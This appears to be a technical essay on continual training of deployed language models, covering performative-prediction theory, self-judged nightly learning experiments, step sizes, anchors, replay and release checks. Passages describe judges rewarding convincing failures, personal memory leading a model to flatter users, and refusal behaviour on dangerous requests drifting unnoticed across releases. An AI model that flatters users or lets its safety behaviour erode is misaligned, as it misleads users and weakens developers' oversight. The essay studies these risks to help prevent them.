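If a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which change the outcome they predict. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears while the model with weights θ is in use. At step t, the developer collects data from D(θₜ), finds the weights with the lowest average loss on that data, deploys them and repeats. A model is performatively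 stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model.

Whether the process converges depends on three quantities. The sensitivity s limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the weights. (The shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.) The constant β limits how much the gradient changes when a data point changes, and μ is again the smallest curvature of the loss. If G(θ) is the result of retraining on data from D(θ), then

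‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = sβ/μ

Two models a given distance apart lead to data that differ by at most s times that distance. This changes the gradient of the loss by at most sβ times the distance. Because the loss has a curvature of at least μ, its minimum moves by at most ρ = sβ/μ times the distance. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so the process converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

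Perdomo and colleagues also proved that no part of the condition can simply be dropped. If ρ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge. If the loss has no minimum curvature, retraining can alternate between two extremes for ever, however weakly the model affects the data.

In the scalar model with squared error, ρ is the absolute value of κ. Full retraining corresponds to a step of 1, so without noise it gives θₜ₊₁ = a + κθₜ, which converges only when κ lies between −1 and 1. A negative κ means that users push back, for example by asking for brevity after a run of long replies. At κ = −1.5, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but a step of 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.75 at each update and converges quickly. Small steps therefore work well when users push back, but they cannot make the model converge when κ is 1 or more.

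*Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2020) simulates people who alter their details to get a better score from a classifier. Full retraining oscillated wildly, while a method that limited the size of each update reached the equilibrium at five of the six settings shown. The paper does not explain why, but overshooting is a plausible explanation.

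Drusvyatskiy and Xiao also extended the weakened-pull result to models with many weights. They proved that the error the loop introduces into the average correction is at most ρ times the correction the model would receive if users behaved as they do at equilibrium. Unlike the constant error b of biased feedback, this error vanishes at the equilibrium, so the model can still reach it. For small steps, their bound on the squared distance from the equilibrium levels off at about ησ²/[μ(1 − ρ)], where σ² is the noise variance. This level depends on the strength of the loop in the same way as the scalar formula.

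The main example has two weights, and the target of each is ρ times the other. Neither weight affects its own target, but the pull falls to 1 − ρ when both move in the same direction. In simulations with a constant step of 0.01, the squared distance levelled off at a value that depended on both the step and ρ. At ρ = 1.25 the weights can diverge. A chatbot could have such a loop if long replies led users to ask broader questions and broader questions called for longer replies, and a developer who studied either habit alone would not see the problem.

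### A stable model need not be the best one

Retraining would not change a stable model, but that model may not be the one that performs best. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose there are two equally common situations. In the first, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the true probability is ½ + 0.1 + 0.2θ. In the second, the forecast is ½ − θ, and the true probability is ½ − 0.1 − 0.2θ.

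The stable model has θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125. It forecasts 62.5%, and the coin lands heads 62.5% of the time. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.4) = 0.167, where the model forecasts 66.7% and the true probability is only 63.3%. The error is lower even though the forecast is too high, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

In the scalar model with constant noise, the stable point and the best point coincide. They differ when the model can also influence how variable the feedback is, as it does with the coin. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between the two points is at most proportional to the sensitivity s, so they are close when the model's influence is weak.

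The model with the lowest loss may not be the best for users, since it may achieve that loss by making people more predictable. Neither solution accounts for how the model has changed what people want. In the reply-length example with biased readings, the chatbot writes 250-word replies and has led users to want 230 words, but the loss measures only the remaining 20-word gap.

### Users who adapt slowly

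Users take time to adjust their expectations to a new checkpoint. *Revisiting the Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Markovian Noise* (Hadavi, Mou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a constant step size when the source of the data has a memory. For a chatbot, this means that users have a state, such as their current habits, and their next state depends on both their present one and the model's weights.

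The first theorem covers the case in which feedback would still pull the model back after users had fully adapted (κ below 1 in the scalar model). For small enough steps, the starting error then fades exponentially, leaving an average squared error of order η. The loop therefore raises the noise floor but doesn't change how it scales with the step size.

A second theorem guarantees that the model and its users settle into a single long-run pattern from any starting point, but it requires a much stricter condition. Even if users completely forget their previous state at every update, the data can change by only about 1/128 of a unit for each unit change in the weights. The scalar model settles at any κ between 0 and 1, so this limit probably reflects the method of proof more than a real point at which the system stops settling.

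The average weight can also differ from the equilibrium by an amount of order η. A curved pull causes part of this shift, as it would without a feedback loop. The rest arises because users' habits still reflect earlier checkpoints. Hadavi and colleagues bound the total shift but could not derive an exact formula for it, so their theorem does not guarantee that extrapolating from two step sizes would cancel it.

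### When influence is strong or abrupt

All these guarantees assume that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data, which is often false. Schools in Wisconsin gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jumped at that cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite this case in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* and use an example from the original theory to show what can go wrong. If the target is 1 when the model's weight is at most ½ and 0 when it is higher, no stable model exists, and full retraining moves the weight back and forth between 0 and 1.

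Farina and Perdomo get round this by using a mixture of checkpoints. They consider any no-regret training method, meaning one whose average loss over a long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight on the same data. If the developer picks one of the run's checkpoints at random for each use, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. In the example, small gradient steps keep the weight hovering around ½, so about half the targets are 0 and half are 1, and no fixed weight would have done better than ½.

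This qualifies the statement that nothing holds a model at κ ≥ 1, though it is not very reassuring. No-regret guarantees usually require the weights to stay within a limited range. Suppose that κ = 1.1, the equilibrium is at 150 words and the software caps replies at 1,000. A chatbot that drifts upwards will end at the cap, where users want 1,085 words. No permitted length suits them better, so the model is stable, but only because the cap prevents longer replies. The results for gradient descent also assume a convex loss, and a large network's loss is not convex.

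A single stable model can be hard to find even when one exists. If ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a family of problems with no known efficient method. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that finding a stable mixture takes roughly as many deployments as the number of weights times the logarithm of the desired precision, and proves that at high precision no method can do much better in the worst case. A model with a trillion weights and 1,750 checkpoints a year could not come close to that many deployments. When ρ is at most 1, however, the average of a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture is itself a stable model.

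### Attempts that become lessons

A model that trains on its own attempts influences the feedback it receives, even if its users never change. Cursor's Composer trains this way, and when it began asking questions instead of making risky edits, Cursor had fewer edits to learn from. This influence is more direct in models that train on text they have just generated.

A simple calculation shows how such a loop can first help and then harm. Suppose a judge selects which attempts the model is trained on, and after each round the model succeeds at the same rate as the attempts the judge accepted. The model initially succeeds 13% of the time, and the judge accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures. Each round then multiplies the odds of success by 12, so the model soon becomes nearly perfect despite the judge's errors.

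Now suppose one attempt in a thousand is a convincing failure, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, more often than it accepts a real success. The success rate still rises to 97% after three rounds, because ordinary failures disappear, and a test at that point would make the model look excellent. But the ratio of convincing failures to successes grows by half every round, so the success rate falls to 88% after seven rounds and 31% after fourteen.

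### Nightly learning in a simulated shop

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) observed a similar rise and fall in small language models that trained every night on their own work. The study consists of 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Most used the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model attempted 30 new shopping requests and a simulated user reacted. A judge chose the attempts worth learning from, and overnight a training program used them to update a small set of added weights. The program also repeated the 150 most recent training examples each night.

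Most mornings, the model took an exam of 50 requests that it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared five arrangements over 14 days, with five lives each. (One life crashed and is missing from the self-judging group.)

| Who judged the attempts | Average score on day 14 | Failures among the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own score (true outcome) | 63 | none |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 | none |
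| The model itself | 27 | 17–47% |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 | 17–47% |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14 | – |

The model judged by the true outcome reached 62 within a week and stayed there. The self-judging models learned almost as fast, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 each had fallen below its day-7 score. The range for the self-judging models covers several experiments. With so few lives, their final scores were not reliably higher than those of a model that did no learning.

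More time did not help in a second experiment, where five models that judged themselves after hearing the user ran for a full year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell back to its starting value of 15 within another eight days. At the end of the year it was 5, and three of the five models scored zero. A model trained on true outcomes still scored 61 on day 365.

Smaller training steps did not prevent the decline either. Kongsilp tried four designs for the added weights, including one whose learning rate halved every four days and two that regularly froze the old weights and added new ones. Average exam scores for all four fell from between 46 and 53 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14. In the halving design, all the training between those two exams amounted to about two nights at the original rate. Shrinking the steps removes noise, but it cannot correct updates that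 push the model in the wrong direction.

These scores mostly measure whether the model buys anything at all. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of its 15 steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something on 99%, but the average quality of a purchase changed little, from 67 to 63. In the lives that collapsed, the model almost stopped buying.

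### Thanks for a failed attempt

When a model judges itself, its judgement can drift as the model changes. To prevent this, Kongsilp trained a separate reader whose weights stayed fixed throughout each life. The reader saw the user's request and reaction, but never the result. With a simulated user who reacted plainly to each outcome, the five lives that used the first version of the reader averaged 40 on day 14. Four of them reached between 34 and 59, although the reader accepted at most seven lessons per life, compared with about 250 from the true outcome.

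The next experiment used a more realistic user, who sometimes complained politely, gave vague answers or gave up with warm thanks. With the second version of the reader, two lives reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of these three, the reader had mistaken one to three polite give-ups for successes. In one case, the reader gave its top score when the model had bought nothing and the user said "thank you so much for trying" before leaving. From then on, these models failed almost every time, and failures made up 96–100% of all their lessons.

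The damage was smaller when each lesson counted once, however many steps it took, and training waited for five new lessons, but two of five lives still collapsed. Each collapse took only one night because a handful of lessons made up the whole batch, whereas the exits described earlier took long runs of unlucky batches.

A third version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of models trained on true outcomes. The fifth had learned from one polite give-up on the first night and fell to zero.

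### Clean lessons that still faded

Scores in the four successful lives fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, no better than self-judging, even though failures made up only 2–10% of their lessons. Models trained on true outcomes still averaged 62.

One difference was that the careful reader accepted about two lessons a day, while the true outcome supplied about twenty. Scarcity is a weak explanation on its own, because the first reader's models had even fewer lessons and most kept their gains for two weeks. The lessons may also have been too similar, as the careful reader accepted only 10–13% of the models' good attempts. Kongsilp did not establish the cause and proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. If those models also lost their gains, the cause would be the number of lessons.

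The share of failures among a model's lessons in the first 14 days predicted its final score well. Across 97 lives, the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. The correlation was −0.61 without the lives judged by true outcomes, and among the self-judging models alone, the share only weakly separated good lives from bad.

The correlation is also partly circular, because a collapsed model gives its judge mostly failures to assess. The careless judge from the earlier calculation accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures. With this same judge, failures make up 5% of the accepted answers a model learns from if it succeeds 60% of the time, but 43% if it succeeds 10% of the time.

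The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven included a failure among the first night's lessons, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher and one never learned anything.

### Customers who cannot see the result

The shop's simulated users knew whether each purchase was right. In a final experiment, the models served airline and retail customers in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. These customers see the conversation but not the company's database, so they may thank an agent that has changed the wrong booking.

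The third reader interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. A better reader would not have helped, because the customers' words did not show whether an attempt had succeeded.

Correct lessons also had a downside here. When its attempts were judged by their true outcomes, the same model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. Its overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often, so training on successes probably concentrated its learning on what it already did well. The evidence is thin, with three lives per condition and no comparison model that did not learn.

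### What small models and simulated users can show

In simulation, Kongsilp could see the true outcome of every attempt and repeat the same weeks with a different judge, neither of which is possible in a live service. The experiments therefore show that nightly learning can raise a model's score for a week and then ruin it, and that a few wrong lessons can be enough to cause the decline.

These results cannot show how often this happens with real users, because Kongsilp wrote the shopper's behaviour, including a chance of about one half that the shopper would give up when the model bought nothing. Real people may be blunter, or may leave without saying anything. The third reader was also not a fully independent test, because its instructions included an example almost identical to a give-up that had fooled the second reader.

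Larger models may judge their own work better, so self-judging might decay more slowly in them, or not at all. The judges' accuracy may not explain the whole difference in scores, because with every judge except the true outcome, the model also got a second try at failed purchases and was trained to prefer the successful retry. A habit as simple as pressing the purchase button may also be easier to learn, and to lose, than the skills of a coding model.

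Batch size matters most when applying the results to a service like Composer. On the first night, the models with a separate reader had at most six lessons, so one user who politely gave up could dominate the update. Cursor trains on billions of tokens from many users, so a single misread reaction would barely affect the update. Large batches don't help when many users thank the model for work with the same failure they can't see, such as a hidden security flaw.

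## Trading adaptivity against stability

To reduce random variation, a developer can shrink the step size, average checkpoints, tie the model to a fixed reference, freeze its weights or test each release more strictly. Each of these makes the model adapt more slowly to its users or limits what it can learn from them, and only some also reduce systematic error.

### Estimating noise and movement during a run

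The best constant step depends on the noise variance r and on the target's movement, which a developer has to estimate while the model is in use. Every update supplies one relevant number, the gap yₜ − θₜ between the latest reading and the current weight. For a wandering target in the scalar model, let S₀ be the average squared gap and S₁ the average product of two successive gaps. With V again the average squared error, the update rule gives

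S₀ = r + V

S₁ = (1 − η)V − ηr

Combining these with the earlier formula for V gives

r = (1 − η)S₀ − S₁

q = η²S₀ + 2ηS₁

At the best step size, S₁ is zero. A positive S₁ means that successive corrections tend to point the same way, so the step is too small. A negative S₁ means that corrections tend to overshoot, so the step is too large.

The sign of S₁ takes a long time to establish. In the reply-length example with r = 400, q = 1 and η = 0.1, S₁ is about −16, which is small compared with an S₀ of 426. After a year of 1,750 updates, the standard error would be about 16 for the estimate of r but about 2 for the estimate of q, twice q's true value. A maximum-likelihood fit, which also uses the products of gaps further apart, would reduce the standard error of q to about 0.3.

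Correlated noise is a worse problem because it looks like movement in the target. If the target is fixed but the errors in successive batches have a correlation of 0.5, the formulas give a q of 36 and an r of 182, for which the best step would be 0.36. The developer would then raise the step when they should lower it.

In published methods, too, r is easier to estimate than q. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (2023) estimates the noise from a running average of prediction errors and leaves online estimation of the movement to future work. *KOALA* (2021), an optimiser for ordinary training, estimates movement from the squared distance between the weights and their own recent average. In the scalar model this estimate is too high, because the weight fluctuates even when the target is still. With a fixed target, r = 1 and η = 0.1, the estimate is 0.024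 instead of zero.

### When to cut the step and when to raise it

A simpler approach is to keep a large step while the model is making progress and cut it once progress stops. In 1983 Georg Pflug proposed a test based on successive gradients, which on average point in the same direction while the model approaches its target and in opposite directions once it only fluctuates around it. Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the test fails even on a quadratic loss. The signal is only of order η, so the test needs more than about 1/η² updates to detect it, while the model stops making progress after about 1/η. At η = 0.01, the test needs roughly 10,000 updates, or nearly six years of five-hour cycles, to detect that progress stopped within weeks. With fewer updates and a small step, the sign of the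 test statistic is nearly random.

Pesme and colleagues instead measure how far the weights have moved since the last cut. This distance grows quickly at first, and the method cuts the step again when it levels off. When they trained an image-recognition network, the method cut the step at around epoch 140 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), close to the hand-tuned choice of 150. Test accuracy had already stopped rising by epoch 50, but cutting the step then led to a worse final result. Pesme and colleagues have not proved that the method works, and it assumes a fixed target. The distance never levels off if the target moves steadily, and levels off only temporarily if the target wanders. In any case, the cuts should stop at the best constant step, as in the schedule of Cutler and colleagues.

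A sudden jump in the target calls for a larger step. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) analyses a target that stays constant between jumps. Its method averages all readings since the last restart, which is equivalent to using steps of 1/t, where t is the number of those readings. After each new reading, it compares the averages before and after every possible dividing point. If the two averages differ by enough, it discards the old readings and restarts with a step of 1.

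A missed jump leaves outdated readings in the average, which makes the next jump harder to detect. Even so, Gafni and colleagues argue against trying to catch every change, because missing a small or brief one adds little error. They prove that with S jumps in T updates, the total squared error grows at most in proportion to (S + 1) log T, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. With a constant step size, the total grows in proportion to T.

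For a single year, the constant factors matter more than these growth rates. Suppose the best reply length jumps once, halfway through the year, and r is 400. With the false-alarm setting at 5%, a rough calculation gives the following:

| Size of the jump | Time to detect it | Typical distance, restart method | Typical distance, best constant step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 8 weeks | 3.9 words | 2.2 words (step of 0.012) |
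| 50 words | 2 days | 3.9 words | 5.0 words (step of 0.06) |

The restart method is better for the large jump and worse for the small one. But the developer can use it without knowing the size of the jump in advance, which they would need to know to choose the best constant step.

*An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (2025) detects changes in the learning target by running several copies of a learner, each of which resets its step size on a different schedule. While the target is fixed, the copies all converge on it, so a large difference between them indicates that the target has changed. For a trillion-weight model, the copies would need a lot of extra memory and compute.

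### A separate step size for each weight

Some weights need to change quickly and others hardly at all. IDBD, which Richard Sutton published in 1992, learns a step size for each weight using a rule similar to the test on S₁. IDBD keeps a fading sum of each weight's recent corrections. The weight's step size grows when a new correction has the same sign as this sum and shrinks when it has the opposite sign.

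*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) tested IDBD on a problem with 20 weights, of which 15 should stay at zero and five should occasionally flip between 1 and −1. IDBD did as well as a method that was given in advance the list of weights that change. Adam and the related optimiser RMSProp did slightly worse than a single well-chosen step size for all the weights. Both divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. When a target starts to move faster, the errors and gradients grow, so these optimisers reduce the step size when they should increase it. On a wandering target whose speed changed every 50,000 updates, RMSProp adjusted its step size in the wrong direction, while IDBD followed the best step size closely.

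Cursor trained Composer 2 with Adam, so the same thing could happen there, but nobody has tested this at that scale. Replacing Adam with IDBD would be hard because IDBD has its own step size, which controls how fast the other step sizes change. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best value of this setting shifted by five orders of magnitude. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) adds that a run of corrections in the same direction can make a step grow out of control. Sutton capped the steps to prevent this, which gives the developer more settings to choose.

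FADE, the method in *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026), instead adapts the rate at which each weight decays towards zero. On the same 20-weight problem without noise, the average squared prediction error was 3.63 with a single step size, 1.49 with IDBD, 1.65 with FADE and 1.25 with IDBD and FADE together. In a small neural network whose outputs had to follow targets moving at three different speeds, FADE's error was roughly half that of the best standard optimiser.

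Much of FADE's benefit may come from where it applies weight decay. On an image task whose labels were reshuffled every 2,500 images, FADE averaged 80.7% accuracy, but a well-chosen fixed decay on the final layer alone reached 80.1%. FADE's main advantage there is that it does not need a good initial guess. In a finished language model, decay towards zero would erase what the model had learned before release, so a developer would need to decay the weights towards their released values instead.

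### What smaller steps gave up in an experiment

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, measured the harm and benefit of updates at several step sizes. In test-time training, a model changes some of its weights while it reads or writes. A small language model generated text in chunks of 1,024 tokens and updated itself on each chunk, and Luo and colleagues tested how well it predicted human-written text. The harm is the increase in prediction loss compared with a model that did not keep these updates, and the benefit is the reduction in loss when the model learned from human text instead. Both are measured in nats. An increase of one nat makes the correct token about 2.7 times less probable on average.

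| Size of each update | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.101 |
| 1 (normal) | 1.19 | 0.092 |
| 1/2 | 1.03 | 0.081 |
| 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.068 |
| 1/8 | 0.86 | 0.054 |
| 1/16 | 0.39 | 0.041 |

No setting removed the harm while keeping the benefit. Cutting the updates to an eighth reduced the harm by 28% and the benefit by 41%. Cutting them to a sixteenth reduced the harm by 68% and the benefit by 55%, although the 95% interval for the harm runs from 0.17 to 0.64.

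The harm came from a feedback loop, not from ordinary noise. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the training text, more than 98% of the harm disappeared, even though the learner still updated on every chunk. Making every update smaller slows such a loop, but it also slows useful learning.

### Averaging when the target moves

A common way to average checkpoints is a moving average, which gives older ones less weight:

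average after update t = α × (previous average) + (1 − α) × θₜ

At α = 0.99, the moving average covers roughly the last 100 checkpoints. *FlyPrompt* (2026) shows that if checkpoints had independent errors, the average would have (1 − α)/(1 + α) of their variance, or 0.5%. *MaP* (2025) also assumes independent errors, but for a plain average. In the scalar model at η = 0.1, neighbouring checkpoints share most of their errors, so the moving average still has 9% of the variance of a single checkpoint.

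The average also adds a lag of α/(1 − α) updates, or 99 updates at α = 0.99. The table uses the earlier examples, with r = 1 and a target that moves by 0.01 per update.

| Step size | Released model | Squared error, wandering target | Squared error, steady target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | latest checkpoint | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | moving average | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | latest checkpoint | 0.010 | 1.0 |
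| 0.01 | moving average | 0.015 | 4.0 |

For the wandering target, averaging corrects a step that is ten times too large, but it increases the error by about 50% if the step is already right. With Gaussian noise and movement, that increase follows from the earlier theorem, because the average uses no additional readings. For the steady target, averaging over so many checkpoints increases the error at both step sizes.

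Experiments on real networks mostly show the benefit, because their targets hardly move. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that averaging the last four checkpoints of a language model trained with a constant step improved its predictions, and the spacing between the checkpoints made little difference. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) compared averaging with shrinking the step across a suite of training tasks. Averaging produced a better model during training, but using it instead of shrinking the step consistently gave worse final results. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, weights varied less between consecutive checkpoints with shrinking steps alone than with averaging alone, and least with both.

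Averaging also makes the feedback off-policy if users receive the averaged model, because they react to that model and not to the copy that the updates change. Cursor's five-hour cycle is meant to keep feedback on-policy. A smaller update step avoids the mismatch between the two models.

### Anchors

The reference model for an anchor is usually the version before live training began. Suppose that feedback pulls a weight towards the target with strength h, and the anchor pulls it towards θ_ref with strength λ. The two pulls balance at

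θ = (hθ* + λθ_ref) / (h + λ)

so the weight settles λ/(h + λ) of the way back from the target to the reference. For small steps, with c again the variance of the noise in a correction, the variance around that point is

variance = ηc / [2(h + λ)]

With η = 0.01, c = 1 and an anchor of λ = 0.1, the effect depends strongly on how much pull the feedback already exerts:

| Feedback pull h | Typical fluctuation without anchor | Typical fluctuation with anchor | Share of the way back to the reference |
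|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 91% |
| 0 | grows without limit | 0.22 | 100% |

The anchor therefore has the most effect where feedback is weak or absent, which is where safety behaviour could drift unnoticed. But it also blocks nearly all learning in directions where feedback pulls only weakly. If the reference is right, the anchor reduces systematic error. For example, if λ equals h, the correct reference is 150 words and readings are 20 words too high, the chatbot settles at 160 words instead of 170.

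The reference becomes outdated when the best behaviour changes over time. If the best reply length grows by 0.1 words per update, it grows by 175 words in a year, and an anchor a tenth as strong as the feedback would leave the model's replies 16 words too short by the end of that year. The developer can replace the reference with a recent checkpoint, but each new reference also includes any unwanted drift that has built up since the last replacement.

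*Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (Galashov, Titsias and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses how well the current weights predict new data to estimate how much the target has moved. When the method detects movement, it shifts the weights part of the way back towards their starting values and raises the step size so that they can adapt again. It is meant to keep small networks able to learn. For a language model, the starting values would have to be the released model's weights.

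The extreme case is a full reset. Luo and colleagues found that restoring the original weights every eight chunks removed 94% of the harm and kept 44% of the benefit. Scaling updates to a sixteenth of their size kept a similar share of the benefit but removed only 68% of the harm. The results come from separate sets of runs, but they suggest that frequent resets can offer a better trade-off than very small steps.

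### Do anchors prevent forgetting?

Developers of language models usually keep an updated model close to a reference model by penalising changes in its outputs instead of its weights. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets.

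*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound. If a reply has H tokens and the average divergence per token on old tasks is D, then a success rate on those tasks can change by at most about

√(HD/2)

For replies of 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound allows the rate of a dangerous reply to rise by up to 22 percentage points, which gives little protection against rare misbehaviour. For the bound to guarantee a rise of no more than 1 in 10,000, the divergence for the whole reply would have to be at most 0.00000002.

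Experiments suggest that the KL penalty is not the main reason reinforcement learning preserves old skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in both Llama and Qwen models than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They traced the difference to on-policy data, not to the penalty. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) also found no extra forgetting without the penalty, although training became unstable on the later tasks.

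These results are encouraging for live training, which uses mostly on-policy data, but they cover only common skills over a short series of tasks. The scalar model predicts that an anchor matters most over thousands of updates and for behaviour that the feedback rarely covers, and neither study tested those conditions.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes earlier examples into each new batch. If a share ρ of the batch is old, the scalar model settles at (1 − ρ)θ* + ρθ_old. Replay therefore acts like an anchor where old and new examples conflict. Unlike an anchor, it pulls only in directions that affect the old examples. A developer who mixes in examples of correct refusals restores a pull toward them and leaves the model free to learn other behaviour.

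Luo and colleagues replaced some of the model's self-written chunks with human text and found that the spacing of the human text matters as well as the amount. Replacing 10% of the chunks at even intervals left 37% of the harm, and replacing 20% left 7%. With 31% human text, even spacing left 6% of the harm, but grouping the same text into bursts left about 60%, because the model then wrote up to twelve chunks in a row. For a deployed model, this favours including some trusted data in every update over making a large correction once a month.

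*SuRe* (2025) prioritises examples that the model predicts poorly, and combines replay with a moving average of the weights. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) also averages weights, because a large and varied store of old examples makes the gradients noisier. Replay cannot protect behaviour that the stored examples don't cover. For example, conventional safety examples did little to stop the simulated therapy chatbot from giving harmful advice.

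### Frozen weights with a small memory

A developer can also keep the weights fixed and store what the model learns outside them. The weights then cannot drift randomly, and the developer can inspect or delete what is stored.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a frozen model with an external memory on 97 simulated banking tasks. The model attempted each task four times and wrote a short rule for later use after each attempt. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory. The ratio was 2.6 when it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With a stronger model, such corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%.

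These gains partly reflect the model remembering answers to tasks it had already seen. The feedback also contained no errors, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Success was not fully stable. When the version that received only the verdict solved a task on one attempt, it solved it again on the next 88% of the time.

*Retrievable Gradients* (2026) proposes a compromise between memory and training. The method stores a separate weight adjustment for each document and applies the relevant ones to fixed base weights when a question arrives. The adjustments never accumulate, so the base model cannot drift.

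*Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) also uses memory, but keeps a separate record of at most 324 bytes for each user. A frozen model scores a short list of options, and the user accepts the top choice or picks another. Each correction changes the record by no more than needed to put the preferred option ahead, up to a fixed cap. Accuracy rose from 39.4% to 44.8%, compared with 42.4% for a model that reread the user's last four interactions. Deleting the record restores the original model exactly.

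Personal memory eases conflicts between users' tastes and keeps one user's mistaken approval from affecting other users. However, one person gives few reactions, so the feedback is noisy, and if that person rewards flattery, a memory that adapts to them will lead the model to flatter them. Feng and colleagues' method also requires a fixed list of options, so it does not apply directly to open-ended replies.

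### Release checks

A release check can stop a bad checkpoint whatever caused it, but rare failures require very large tests. If a checkpoint misbehaves with probability p on each test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, this must be at most 5%, which requires

n ≈ 3/p = 30,000

tests without a single failure. For 1,750 checkpoints a year, that is about 52 million tests. The requirement also rejects good checkpoints. One that misbehaves only once in 100,000 replies, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 30,000 tests.

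Small risks add up over many releases. If each release has a 0.1% chance of being a bad checkpoint that slipped through, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 83%

This assumes that releases fail independently. If bad checkpoints come in runs of five but their average number per year stays the same, there are fewer episodes and the chance falls to about 30%, but each episode lasts longer.

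Releasing once a day instead of every five hours lowers the 83% to 31%. In the reply-length example, waiting up to five updates adds at most half a word of lag, which is small compared with the typical distance of 4.9 words. The main drawback is that the feedback is then about an older version than the one being trained. Delays from testing have the same effect.

Luo and colleagues tested a program that checks each update before keeping it. The program compares how well the old and new weights predict separate human text, and rejects the update if prediction gets worse. When the model learned from its own writing, the program accepted only 22 of 936 updates and reduced the harm from 3.18 nats to 0.07. When the model learned from human text, the program accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the model improved slightly more than when it kept every update.

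The results also show why developers should test the exact model that users will receive. In one variant, all 113 updates passed when the program tested each one separately against the same starting weights, but applying them all together raised the prediction loss by 1.09 nats.

Late in the runs, the median harm from learning a passage was close to zero, but the mean was 0.75 nats, and four of the 24 text sequences accounted for every large failure. Sampling a few updates would not have been enough to find these failures.

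Whether updating helps also depends on the measure. In a simulated shop, keeping every update raised the average reward from 0.33 to 0.44 but lowered the share of tasks completed exactly from 16% to 10.5%. When the program checked updates on separate shopping tasks, it kept only 10 of 180 blocks of updates, and the share was 18.5%.

A check can find only the failures it tests for, and realistic tests are hard to build. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes the user as the hardest part of the production environment to simulate. A check should also compare each checkpoint with a fixed standard, not just with the previous release. If the check allows the refusal rate on dangerous requests to drop by 0.05 percentage points with each release, the rate could fall by 88 points in a year even though every release passes.

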